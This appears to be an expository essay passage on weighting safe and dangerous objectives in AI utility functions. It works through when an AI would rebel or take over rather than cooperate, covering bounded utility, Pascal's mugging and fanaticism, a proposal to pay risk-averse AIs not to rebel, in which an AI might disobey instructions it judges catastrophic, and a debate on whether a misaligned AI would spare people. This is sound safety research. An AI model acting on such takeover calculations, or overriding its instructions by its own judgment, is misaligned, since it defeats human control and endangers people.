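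Suppose S is 1 if the AI gets its payment, D is 1 if it takes control, and both are otherwise 0, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the AI cooperates, it is sure to be paid and scores 0.9. If it rebels, it has a probability q of getting both control and the payment, and otherwise gets neither. Rebelling therefore has an expected score of 0.9q + 0.1q = q, so the AI rebels only if its chance of success is above 90%. The margin of S is 1 − q, the chance that rebelling loses the payment. If the AI thinks there is only an 80% chance that the developers will pay, cooperating is worth 0.72, and it will rebel if its chance of success is above 72%.

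### Are bounded maximisers safe?

Bounding D makes R finite, without which the threshold would be useless, but bounding S puts no lower limit on m. People sometimes argue that an agent with a bounded utility function is safe because it soon has nearly everything it can get and little reason to do anything drastic. The usual objection is that m may be zero or negative.

Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Once one car is pink, painting more adds no utility, but the AI can never be completely certain that the first car is pink. It therefore prefers a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success to one with a probability of 0.999, even if the first plan involves converting all reachable matter into pink cars. In that case the margin is −0.0009, and an agent optimising S alone would choose the catastrophe, so S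 was never a safe objective.

Asking the AI for less than the maximum score doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it may carry out any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. The extreme plan also passes, and if S treats all passing plans as equally good, then m is zero and any weight on D, however small, decides between them. Arbital adds that such an agent may find it acceptable to turn itself into a maximiser. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a lazy person who gets the chance to create a hard-working servant. They predict that training an AI not to try too hard would produce only a superficial fix that would fail as the AI became more capable.

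The reply is that drastic plans can fail. Suppose the ordinary way of painting the car fails with probability a, and a takeover fails with probability b and leaves the car unpainted. On the painting objective, the two plans score 1 − a and 1 − b, so the ordinary plan's margin over the takeover is b − a.

| Ordinary plan fails (a) | Takeover fails (b) | Margin | Tolerable weight on D if R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
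| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.099 | about 9% |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | −0.0009 | none |

An AI that is already 99.9% sure of success can raise its chance by at most 0.1 percentage points, so it would attempt a takeover only if the takeover were more than 99.9% likely to work. An AI with an unbounded utility function might accept much worse odds if the possible gain were large enough.

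Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) builds a safety proposal on this reply. In it, Thornley and MacAskill propose that developers train AIs so that each extra unit of resources is worth less to them than the last. Their ideal utility function for a wealth of w dollars is 1 − exp(−αw), which levels off at 1. With α = 0.01, an AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe. The chance at the universe has an expected utility of at most 0.5, and the chance at $394 has slightly more, because $394 has a utility of about 0.9805. With an α 10,000 times smaller, the sum needed rises to about $3.9 million, which could still be a reasonable price for the work of a very capable AI.

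The authors acknowledge a limit to this proposal. If an AI thinks it has a 99% chance of taking over and a 98% chance of being paid, no payment is large enough, because even an infinite one has an expected value of only 0.98, compared with 0.99 for attempting a takeover. They expect many AIs to be less confident, because a training run might fail, monitors might be watching, and an apparent opportunity to take over might be a test.

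The reply also requires the agent's whole utility function to level off. Thornley and MacAskill consider training an AI to get diminishing utility from "points" that developers control. They warn that such an AI might also care about paperclips, and that its attitude to paperclips might make it nearly risk-neutral about resources. The paperclip objective would then be D. Thornley and MacAskill prefer to use real money and computing power, which can serve almost any goal, and conjecture that training an AI's attitude to these would also shape its other goals.

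A failed takeover must also lower the agent's score on S. An AI could paint the car first and then seize the neighbourhood to stop anyone repainting it. If the people who defeated it would leave the car pink, the attempt would risk almost none of that score. A deadline that makes S depend only on the car's colour at noon removes the motive for guarding the car afterwards. But then nothing the AI does after noon can change its score on S, so m is zero and D determines what it does, however small its weight.

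An experiment with small trained agents supports part of the objection and adds a complication. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, placed agents in grid worlds where they had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal or an object. The agents earned one reward for finishing and another for relieving three artificial "needs": to explore, to grasp things and to open doors. The reward for relieving needs could total at most 0.75 per episode. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs at once but did nothing for the task.

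In the first environment, agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it. In the second, they learned it in 20 of 20 runs without the reset action and in 0 of 20 with it. But Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each environment and found that in every one, some policy that finished the task scored higher than any policy that never did. The agents were trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and those with the reset action almost always failed to find such a policy. The threshold m/(m + R) applies to an agent that finds the best policy, so a positive margin doesn't guarantee that a trained system will behave as well as its objective allows.

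Metoyer also computed the exact optimum in a simplified version of the first environment. The best policy there finished the task but first pressed the reset button once or twice, for a gain of as little as 0.012. The objection predicts this behaviour when an extra step carries no risk. In that case, a penalty of slightly more than 0.011 per press was enough to make the best policy stop pressing. The trained agents needed a larger penalty. They learned the task in 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01, and in all 20 with a penalty of 0.1.

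### Finding a weight, and keeping it safe

Designers who can't calculate m might try to find a safe weight by experiment. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) considers an AI that maximises u − μ × (impact), where u is a bounded goal such as filtering spam, impact measures how far the AI changes the world, and μ sets how heavily impact is penalised. Dividing by 1 + μ turns this into a mixture with a weight of 1/(1 + μ) on u. Low impact is the safe objective S, and u is the dangerous objective D, because a powerful AI could stop spam by shutting down the internet.

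Designers could start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then reduce it until the AI does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. For example, suppose that doing nothing scores 0 on both u and impact, a takeover scores 1 on both, and careful work scores 0.51 on u with an impact of 0.5. Careful work is then the best policy only while μ is between 0.98 and 1.02. If designers lowered μ from 1.05 to 0.95 in one step, they would skip that range, and the AI would go from doing nothing to taking over.

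There may also be no value of μ that makes the AI both safe and useful. If careful work scores 0.5 on u and has an impact of 0.6, it is never the best policy, and the AI goes straight from doing nothing to taking over at μ = 1. Armstrong and Levinstein think this could happen in practice, because the mere news that an AI had done something might affect economic policy and later AI development.

A weight that passed every test can also become unsafe when the agent finds new plans, even if neither objective has changed. Suppose the laboratory robot has a weight of 20% on D and discovers three unsafe plans, one after another. The last column gives the weight on D above which the robot would choose one of the unsafe plans it has found so far.

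| Policy | S | D | Score at e = 0.2 | Limit on e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved procedure (safe) | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | – |
| Force open the supply cupboard | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 71% |
| Use a stolen password | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 33% |
| Take over the site's network | 0.9 | 1 | 0.92 | 9% |

The stolen password reduces m from 0.5 to 0.1. The network takeover leaves m at 0.1 but lets the robot reach the top of D's range for the first time, and the robot chooses the takeover. The designer could have prepared for the takeover by using D's full range of 1 in the formula from the start, but when the cupboard was the only unsafe plan, this would have given a limit of 33%, and a weight of 20% would have looked safe. To do better, the designer would have had to estimate how well plans that nobody had thought of yet would score on S.

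Greater ability doesn't have to make a mixture more dangerous, because new safe plans can raise m, although new unsafe plans can only reduce it or leave it unchanged. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a reason to expect that it often does. In their model, the designer's true preferences score every outcome between −1 and 1, and the agent maximises an imperfect substitute for them. Under the conditions they set out, random or simple behaviour is safe, but an agent that knows its environment well produces a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about those preferences. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results. Metoyer cites supporting experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which more capable agents exploited faulty rewards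 more, sometimes after a sharp transition.

In the example of the pink car, greater ability reduces both a, the chance that ordinary painting fails, and b, the chance that a takeover fails. Even if defenders of bounded utility are right that the takeover will always be the riskier plan, the margin in favour of ordinary painting is b − a, which can never be larger than b. If ordinary painting fails one time in a million and a takeover two times in a million, the AI still prefers ordinary painting, but a weight of two in a million on D is enough to make it choose the takeover.

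## Can a tiny probability dominate when utility is unbounded?

A small enough weight makes a dangerous objective harmless only if that objective has a finite range. Suppose D counts the paperclips the laboratory robot makes, with no upper limit. Then for any positive weight on D, a large enough number of paperclips outweighs everything S offers, even if the robot has only a slim chance of making them.

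### A slim chance of a trillion

Let e be one in a billion. The robot can follow the approved procedure, which scores 1 on S and 0 on D, or attempt a takeover, which scores 0 on S, so the safety margin m is 1. The takeover succeeds with probability q and then scores X on D. Otherwise it scores 0. The totals are

approved procedure: 1 − e

takeover: e × q × X

The robot chooses the takeover once X is greater than (1 − e)/(e × q). If q is one in a thousand, that threshold is about a trillion. Above it, the robot abandons a plan certain to satisfy S for one that fails 999 times in 1,000.

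A smaller e or q raises the payoff needed but never puts it out of reach.

| Weight on D | Chance of success | Takeover wins once X passes about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 1 in a thousand | 1 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a thousand | 1 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 10^25 |

So no positive weight is safe in general. A particular robot may still be safe, because the argument assumes that the chance of success doesn't shrink as fast as the payoff grows. If the chance of winning a prize of X is never more than 1 in X, a plan with a single prize has an expected score on D of at most 1. With m = 1, the robot would then be safe at any weight below one half.

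### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which the payoff can grow without limit while its probability stays the same. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents it as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of a tenfold repayment at 1 in 1,000, but the chance of a 2,000-fold repayment much lower, because he doubts the mugger has that much. As long as his probabilities fall this quickly as the promised repayment grows, he has no reason to hand over his wallet.

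The mugger then claims magical powers that can deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has these powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, regardless of the promise's size. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is nearly 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. If Pascal's utility function gave happy days a weight of only one in a billion, the mugger would have to promise about 10^25 of them, which he could do just as easily.

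Bostrom credits the name to Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), which presents the case as a problem in AI design. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if refused. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. Even 3^^^3, which has one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents more than 7 trillion threes high.

The threat works because of a common formal version of Occam's razor, in which hypotheses that need longer computer programs to describe them are less probable. A short program can specify an enormous number, so the number of lives at stake can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. A person would probably dismiss the threat, but Yudkowsky worries that an AI built to follow the calculation would have no instinct to do so.

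One reply is that the possibilities cancel out, since paying might be as likely to kill that many people as to save them. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) proposes a "many muggers" response within standard decision theory, modelled on the objection to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods. But as Yudkowsky points out, the probabilities would have to cancel exactly. Any small difference, multiplied by 3^^^^3, would still determine what the AI did.

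### When the total has no value

For some agents with unbounded utility, the expected utility of an option doesn't exist. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves this for an agent that gives a positive probability to every computable environment consistent with its observations. The probabilities can be very small, but a computable function must set a positive lower limit on each one. The agent's expected utility is an infinite sum with one term for each hypothesis, and it can converge only if the terms shrink towards zero.

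The proof constructs terms that don't shrink. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs in an ordered list of all computer programs produces on a given input. For any computable function, B(n) exceeds it for infinitely many n. For each n, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits everything the agent has observed and gives a utility of at least B(n) in absolute value. Because of the lower limit on probabilities, the reciprocal of this hypothesis's probability is at most some computable function of n. B(n) exceeds that function infinitely often, and each time it does, probability times utility is at least 1 in absolute value. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

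A later version, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), covers an agent that interacts with its environment repeatedly and whose utility depends on everything it perceives. If its utility is computable and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If its utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

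If S is bounded, D is unbounded and both are computable, their mixture is computable and unbounded for any positive weight on D. An agent of this kind then can't compare the approved procedure with the takeover, because neither has a finite expected utility, and reducing e doesn't change this.

de Blanc describes several ways to avoid the result. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, or have a utility function that no program can compute. Its utility could also depend on the world itself instead of its perceptions, as a person's concern for their family does. In that case the proof doesn't apply, although expected utility might still fail to exist. The simplest remedy, in de Blanc's view, is a bounded utility function, which guarantees convergence.

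### The devil's tickets

However, every remedy has a drawback. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Each swap seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

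Their general argument uses three definitions:

- A theory of value is reckless if, for any sure payoff and any positive probability, some finite prize is large enough that the chance of winning it is better than the sure payoff.
- It is timid if there are cases where no finite increase in a payoff can make up for a slight drop in its probability, however strictly we define "slight".
- It is non-transitive if it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

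If a theory isn't timid, then for any sure payoff, some larger payoff with a slightly lower probability is better. The same is true of that new prospect, so after finitely many steps the probability can be as small as we like. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so the theory is reckless. Every theory must therefore be timid, reckless or non-transitive.

An expected utility maximiser has transitive preferences, so it must be timid or reckless. Beckstead and Thomas show that it is reckless exactly when its utility has no upper bound. An agent without transitive preferences could refuse the last ticket without refusing any single swap, but it could also suffer losses like those of the diner who kept paying to swap pizzas.

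They then apply this to a person who is unsure which theory of value is correct. Suppose each theory ranks prospects by expected utility, and the person does too while respecting every preference the theories share. By Harsanyi's theorem, the person then maximises a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. One unbounded component makes the whole sum unbounded, apart from unusual cases where components cancel. A person with any confidence in a reckless theory must therefore be reckless. The same holds for an agent with a bounded S, an unbounded D and a tiny e.

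### Accepting the gamble

Some philosophers defend recklessness, which they usually call fanaticism. Harris summarises the main defence using a choice about where to donate £1,500. One charity distributes mosquito nets and will probably save a life. The other hopes to simulate brains so that valuable life can continue indefinitely, but the project is very unlikely to succeed and may be physically impossible. If the possible gain is large enough, the second charity has the higher expected value.

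*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that rejecting this conclusion has worse consequences than accepting it. Anyone who rejects it must turn down some attractive trades, and must either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings must also depend on remote events that their choice can't affect, such as events in ancient Egypt. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) finds that fully satisfying the intuition against fanaticism conflicts with three plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be better or worse.

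Accepting the gamble also has strange consequences, as Beckstead and Thomas show with the St Petersburg gamble. It gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. An agent would therefore swap any prize it wins for a new ticket, although the new ticket can only deliver another finite prize. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for every reckless theory, whether or not the theory uses expected utility.

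They also show that, under weak assumptions, a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff. They imagine that our descendants are almost certain infinite payoffs are impossible, and must divide vast resources between building a utopia and researching how to achieve an infinite payoff. If these descendants had the reckless agent's preference, they would probably spend nearly everything on the research and never stop, however sure they became that it would fail.

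Wilkinson's argument concerns moral value. Even if a person ought to accept a tiny chance of enormous moral value, it doesn't follow that a designer should build a robot that accepts a tiny chance of enormously many paperclips. If a designer gives the robot an unbounded dangerous objective D and is willing to let it take that gamble, the designer is accepting the takeover too.

### Bounding the utility

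A bound on D ensures that expected utility exists and makes R finite, so some positive weight becomes tolerable whenever m is positive. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* restates an argument by the economist Robert Aumann that supports bounds for people too. If a person's utility were unbounded, then for any chance of winning, however small, some prize would be so good that the person would prefer a lottery for it to a long and happy life.

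The main argument against bounded utility is that it makes an agent timid. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. In a new version, a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives, except that the mechanism fails for 1% of winning tickets and saves only 999. That looks much better. The next version saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if the mechanism fails, and each later version multiplies the main prize by 10 and saves one fewer life if the mechanism fails. After 1,000 such steps, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may rank this below the original raffle, but then it must reject at least one of the improvements.

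Bounding utility also makes the value of an action depend on things it can't affect. Suppose utility counts good lives anywhere, and distant galaxies already contain enough of them to bring it near its upper bound. Then rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty adds almost no utility.

A tiny probability can still determine what an agent does when its utility function is bounded. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the past was good, as it almost certainly was. Another would give a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory were true. A bounded utility function may favour the second policy, because a world with a good past is already so close to the upper bound that further benefits add very little utility.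 For the same reason, the AI that wanted one pink car might use vast resources because of the remote possibility that the car wasn't pink.

### Making utility strongly concave

A utility function is concave if each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. This makes an agent risk-averse about the number of units, so it would rather have 10 for sure than an even chance of 9 or 11.

A concave utility function can still be unbounded. Suppose D is the number of digits in the robot's paperclip count. With e at one in a billion, q at one in a thousand and m = 1, the takeover has the higher expected utility only if it could produce a number of paperclips with about a trillion digits. Yudkowsky puts the number of atoms in the known universe at about 10^80, which has 81 digits. If the robot were certain it could never make more paperclips than that, the range of D would be about 80, and any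 weight on D below 1 in 81 would be safe.

This protects the robot from gambles with ordinary matter but not from muggers. A mugger can use a few arrows to name a number with far more than a trillion digits, and a robot that gives his promise any fixed probability above zero will accept his offer. The function must level off completely to rule this out.

Other forms of risk aversion have the same limitation. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, an agent can give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes. This reduces the effective probability of a long shot from p to a smaller number r(p). But as Beckstead and Thomas point out, r(p) is still positive, so if utility is unbounded, a large enough payoff will still make the agent prefer the long shot.

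### Ignoring small probabilities

An agent could instead keep an unbounded utility function and treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Beckstead and Thomas trace this idea to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli and cite the philosopher Bradley Monton as a recent defender. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, this approach protects against Pascal's mugging.

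The forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* applies the idea to AI systems. It observes that a 10% chance of a dollar has an expected value of 10 cents because ten such deals would earn a dollar on average. But an agent will never face enough one-in-10-quadrillion deals for the average to be a useful guide.

The simplest version of the rule depends on how we describe outcomes. Suppose someone offers you ten years of happy life with probability one half. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. If we treat each way as a separate outcome, the rule ignores all of them, and the offer is worth nothing.

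Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider an improved rule, which they call tail discounting. The agent sets aside the best and worst payoffs whose combined probability at each end of a gamble is below a threshold, and compares gambles by the expected value of the rest. It uses the extremes only to break ties. But under this rule, a gamble that creates 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold can be worth no more than one that creates a single life with a probability just above it.

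A threshold below one in a thousand would also fail to stop the takeover in the first example, which had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. The takeover would still count in full, and with D unbounded, a large enough payoff would still lead the robot to choose it. A higher threshold would exclude the plan, but the robot might then also ignore a one-in-2,000 chance that an experiment would start a fire.

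### Risk-averse AIs

These drawbacks matter less to a designer than to somebody asking what a rational person should value. Wilkinson, Tarsney, and Beckstead and Thomas ask which prospects really are better. If each life is equally valuable however many there are, preferring a bounded function doesn't change that. But a designer can give an agent a bounded utility function because it makes the agent safer, even if nobody would want to share the agent's values. The drawbacks still matter if the agent has to make large decisions on people's behalf, because it will undervalue the largest benefits.

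Thornley and MacAskill take this approach in Forethought's proposal. Their utility function, 1 − exp(−αw), is bounded and concave, and the wealth w includes the present value of the AI's future payments. They want an upper bound because, without one, however much developers paid an AI and however unlikely it was to win, some possible prize would be large enough to make it rebel. They accept that the resulting preferences look unwise, and write that "AIs' risk attitudes need not seem sensible to us".

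Suppose α is 0.01, and an AI that refuses to rebel is certain to be paid. If it rebels, it gets nothing if the rebellion fails and the universe, which has a utility of at most 1, if it succeeds. The AI therefore cooperates if the utility of the payment is greater than the rebellion's chance of success.

| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Sure payment that is enough |
|---|---|
| 50% | $70 |
| 90% | $231 |
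| 99% | $461 |
| 99.9% | $691 |

By contrast, an AI whose utility is proportional to its resources would give up a 50% chance of taking over only in exchange for more than half the universe.

α can't be too high, because an extremely risk-averse AI would rather take a 99% chance of stealing $10 than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. An AI with α at 0.01 would cooperate.

Thornley and MacAskill also argue that such an AI could still do useful work that involves risk. Hedge funds pay risk-averse traders in ways that encourage them to take bolder risks with the fund's money, and developers could design an AI's payments the same way.

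They discuss several objections. An AI might spend its payments on a rebellion, but they think around 10 cents a day would add little to its power. Outsiders might offer it more, but an AI with this utility function cares more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. Training an AI to be risk-averse might also change its character in unexpected ways, perhaps by making it timid or prone to regret over lost bets, so they recommend experiments to find out.

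An AI might also reason its way out of preferences that look foolish. Thornley and MacAskill reply that its choices would still fit expected utility theory, so nobody could exploit the AI through a series of trades. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worries that AIs would rebel only once they were almost certain to win, depriving people of early warnings. MacAskill answers that an AI that accepted payment to reveal its misalignment would provide a similar warning without the damage.

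More basically, the training might not work, because developers can offer an AI real gambles over hundreds of dollars but can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. They also cite early experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which language models learned risk aversion at low stakes and it carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomically high stakes.

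Other objections arise because the function has an upper limit but no lower one. Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. Its utility function has the same shape, but w is replaced by the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. With α at 0.01, an outcome with 2,000 red paperclips scores about −485 million. The AI would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips, however large, to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome.

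Such an AI might want to take over to prevent catastrophes. Thornley and MacAskill reply that it would value softening a catastrophe almost as much as preventing one, because making 394 blue paperclips would remove about 98% of the loss. So it would still cooperate if it thought payment was more likely than a successful takeover.

They concede that the AI might disobey instructions that would make a catastrophe much more likely. If it expected to receive and spend its payment in 90% of catastrophes, it would tolerate roughly a tenfold increase in their probability. But some instructions might raise a very low risk a thousandfold. They advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

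An upper limit also doesn't protect against the threat in Yudkowsky's original mugging. If D is bounded above but its losses can grow without limit, its range R is still infinite, and no weight on D is small enough in general. To make R finite, the designer has to add a lower limit. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower limit harder to justify as a theory of value, since extra years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. A designer can still choose one, but the agent would then treat a terrible outcome and a far worse one as almost equally bad.

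The proposal's utility function could also serve as the safe component S, with D as some other goal that training failed to remove. Thornley and MacAskill favour the function partly because an AI with it makes the same choices between gambles however rich it is. That holds when the function is the AI's whole utility, but in a mixture, wealth reduces the safety margin. With α at 0.01, a payment of $70 adds about 0.5 to the S of an AI that has nothing, but only about 0.00002 if the AI already has $1,000. If an unsafe plan would cost the AI this payment but not its savings, and D has a range of 1, the tolerable weight on D falls from about one in three to about one in 44,000 as its savings rise from nothing to $1,000.

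## Is some weight on the safe objective enough to protect people?

A tiny weight on the wrong objective can make an agent dangerous. Some researchers hope that, by the same reasoning, an AI devoted almost entirely to something else would spare people because it cared about them slightly. In this case, the dangerous objective D has most of the weight and the safe objective S has a little. Whether people get anything depends on the weight of S and on how quickly S rises with the first resources they receive.

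### Dividing a stock of resources

Suppose an agent can divide a stock of resources as finely as it likes. It gives people a share x and keeps the rest for other uses. Let w be the weight on S, and let D be 1 − x, so that every unit the agent keeps adds the same amount to D.

If S is also linear, with S = x, the agent maximises

w × x + (1 − w) × (1 − x).

If S has weight w, each extra unit given to people adds w to the total and subtracts 1 − w. The agent therefore gives people everything if w is above one half and nothing if it is below, so a weight of 49% on S protects people no better than a weight of zero.

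Now suppose both utilities are logarithmic, so S is log x and D is log(1 − x). The first small share of resources is then very valuable to either objective. Moving a little more to people adds w/x per unit and takes away (1 − w)/(1 − x). These are equal when x = w, so people get 1% of the resources if S has 1% of the weight. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* notes that preferences like these, which give each type of good a fixed fraction of resources, can model how people behave today.

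A third possibility is that S saturates. Suppose S rises steadily from 0 to 1 as people's share grows from nothing to k, then stays flat, while D is again 1 − x. Up to k, each unit for people adds w/k and takes away 1 − w. The agent gives people exactly k if

w > k/(1 + k),

and nothing if w is smaller. With k at one millionth, a weight of about one millionth is enough. This is the earlier limit on D's weight, with k in place of D's full range, because sparing people costs D only k.

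Other shapes fall between these. If S is the square root of x and D is linear, people always get some of the resources, but their share is only about w²/4 when w is small. The table compares the weights needed for people to get at least a millionth of the resources.

| Shape of S | What people get | Weight needed for a millionth |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Everything or nothing | more than 1 in 2 |
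| Square root | About w²/4 when w is small | 1 in 501 |
| Logarithmic, with D logarithmic too | w | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Saturating at a millionth | A millionth or nothing | just over 1 in 1,000,001 |

The weights in the linear and saturating cases assume that S and D both range from 0 to 1. If D instead counted paperclips, and the whole stock could make a trillion of them, a millionth of the stock could make a million. S would then need more than a million times D's weight to protect people.

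### What sparing people would cost

For a very powerful AI, k might be extremely small. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky imagines AIs that surround the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy they collect by about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky expects them to refuse anyway, and compares the request to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion.

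In the saturating model, a weight of one in 2.2 billion on the safe objective, S, would change the answer. Yudkowsky's essay, also published as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, makes a claim that applies only to superintelligences that don't care about people, and it leaves open whether a real one would care slightly.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guesses that an AI could increase its resources by a trillionth to a billionth by killing everyone. He estimates that the main drawback of sparing people, for the AI, is delay, because keeping Earth habitable might slow its expansion by about a month.

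These figures leave out any trouble that people might cause. Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and that an AI might find it easier to take people apart than to watch them forever. If sparing people brings a risk r of losing all of D's value, it lowers D's expected value by about k + r, and w/(1 − w) must be larger than that. With k at one millionth and r at 1%, the weight on S must be about 1%, 10,000 times as much as before.

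Christiano thinks r would be tiny for an AI firmly in power. He argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humanity. Another participant adds that several AI guards for every person would take few resources compared with keeping the people alive. But an AI that is still fighting for control can't treat people as harmless, and one at war with other AIs may not be able to wait a month. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, and puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

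The model also assumes that the agent can protect people using resources that are no more useful to D than any others. This fails if D depends on something people can't live without. One of Christiano's examples is an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. If Earth accounted for half of D's range, the AI would spare it only if S had a weight of more than one third, however many other planets the AI had.

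### Would an AI care slightly about people?

Christiano and Soares argued about this in the comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Soares argues in the post that humans inherited their broad concern for other minds, and that AIs won't acquire it merely by being intelligent. Christiano accepted that such concern isn't guaranteed, but objected to the further suggestion that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them for their atoms.

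Christiano uses "kindness" to mean a willingness to help whatever weak agents exist get what they want. He describes its size variously as the share of resources an agent would spend on it, its weight against the agent's other preferences, and the fraction of the agent's competing parts that are kind. In the resource model, the first two measures agree when both utilities are logarithmic but can differ greatly otherwise. An AI with linear utilities and a 49% weight on kindness would spend nothing on it. Christiano's argument therefore requires both that the AI gives kindness at least a small weight and that a small share of resources can largely satisfy that concern.

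Christiano's main evidence is that humans, the one kind of intelligent mind we can observe, would spend much more than a millionth of their resources on weaker creatures. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would pay more than that for all sorts of causes, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI's preferences are as messy as ours, there are many chances for one of them to be slightly kind. Training would create almost no pressure against a preference that uses so few resources, and AIs also learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind. He thinks these considerations rule out anything like 90% confidence that an AI's kindness would be below a trillionth.

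Soares agreed that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on their preferences "in precisely the right way". But he thinks most of the many ways to satisfy somebody's preferences would go badly. For example, an AI might grant people's wishes literally, so that only the most careful survived. It also isn't obvious whether a kind AI should age a baby that wants to be older.

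Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might agree to spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. Similarly, a mind that cared slightly about people might prefer something close to helping them over actually helping them.

This objection is hard to answer by giving S more weight. Suppose an AI's version of S assigns 1 if people live as they choose and 1.1 if the AI remakes them into something more agreeable, and both outcomes take the same share of resources. Whenever the AI uses that share, it remakes them, even if S has all the weight. The resource model's guarantee of protection holds only when S matches what its designers, or the people it concerns, meant by it.

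Christiano replied that ordinary kindness is less fragile than this. Someone who is trying to help a creature, and sees that it hates the proposed help, will usually try something else. He compared the situation to a weaker species wondering whether humans will murder it. If humans had no reason to kill its members and could talk to them, they could avoid an outcome the members considered as bad as death without fully understanding the species' deeper wishes. Another commenter added that if you are worried about ruining somebody's life by helping, you can leave them alone.

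Others doubted that kindness would last. One commenter expected that an AI that reflected on its values would prefer some idealised relative of humanity to the people who exist. Another argued that evolution stopped shaping humans before they became very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. Christiano agreed that enough training in situations where kindness was a serious liability would eventually remove it, but he did not see why training would normally do so.

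One could also object that an AI with a trillionth of its weight on kindness could just as well have a trillionth on spite, or on pleasure in exercising power over others. Christiano said he was discussing only indifference, and found it quite plausible that an AI's preferences about people would conflict with people's own preferences. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on a small weight, because an AI that can keep people alive with a millionth of its resources can keep them alive and mistreat them with about the same amount. A tiny weight on cruelty is then enough to lead to mistreatment, and what happens to people depends on which of the tiny weights is larger.

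The exchange shifted Soares's view slightly, and he came to think that at least one random misaligned AI in a thousand might keep existing humans alive and warp them to suit its preferences. This change was more about whether people would survive than whether they would be glad to survive. A 2024 post, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly* nice, still described the matter as unresolved and called for a more explicit debate.

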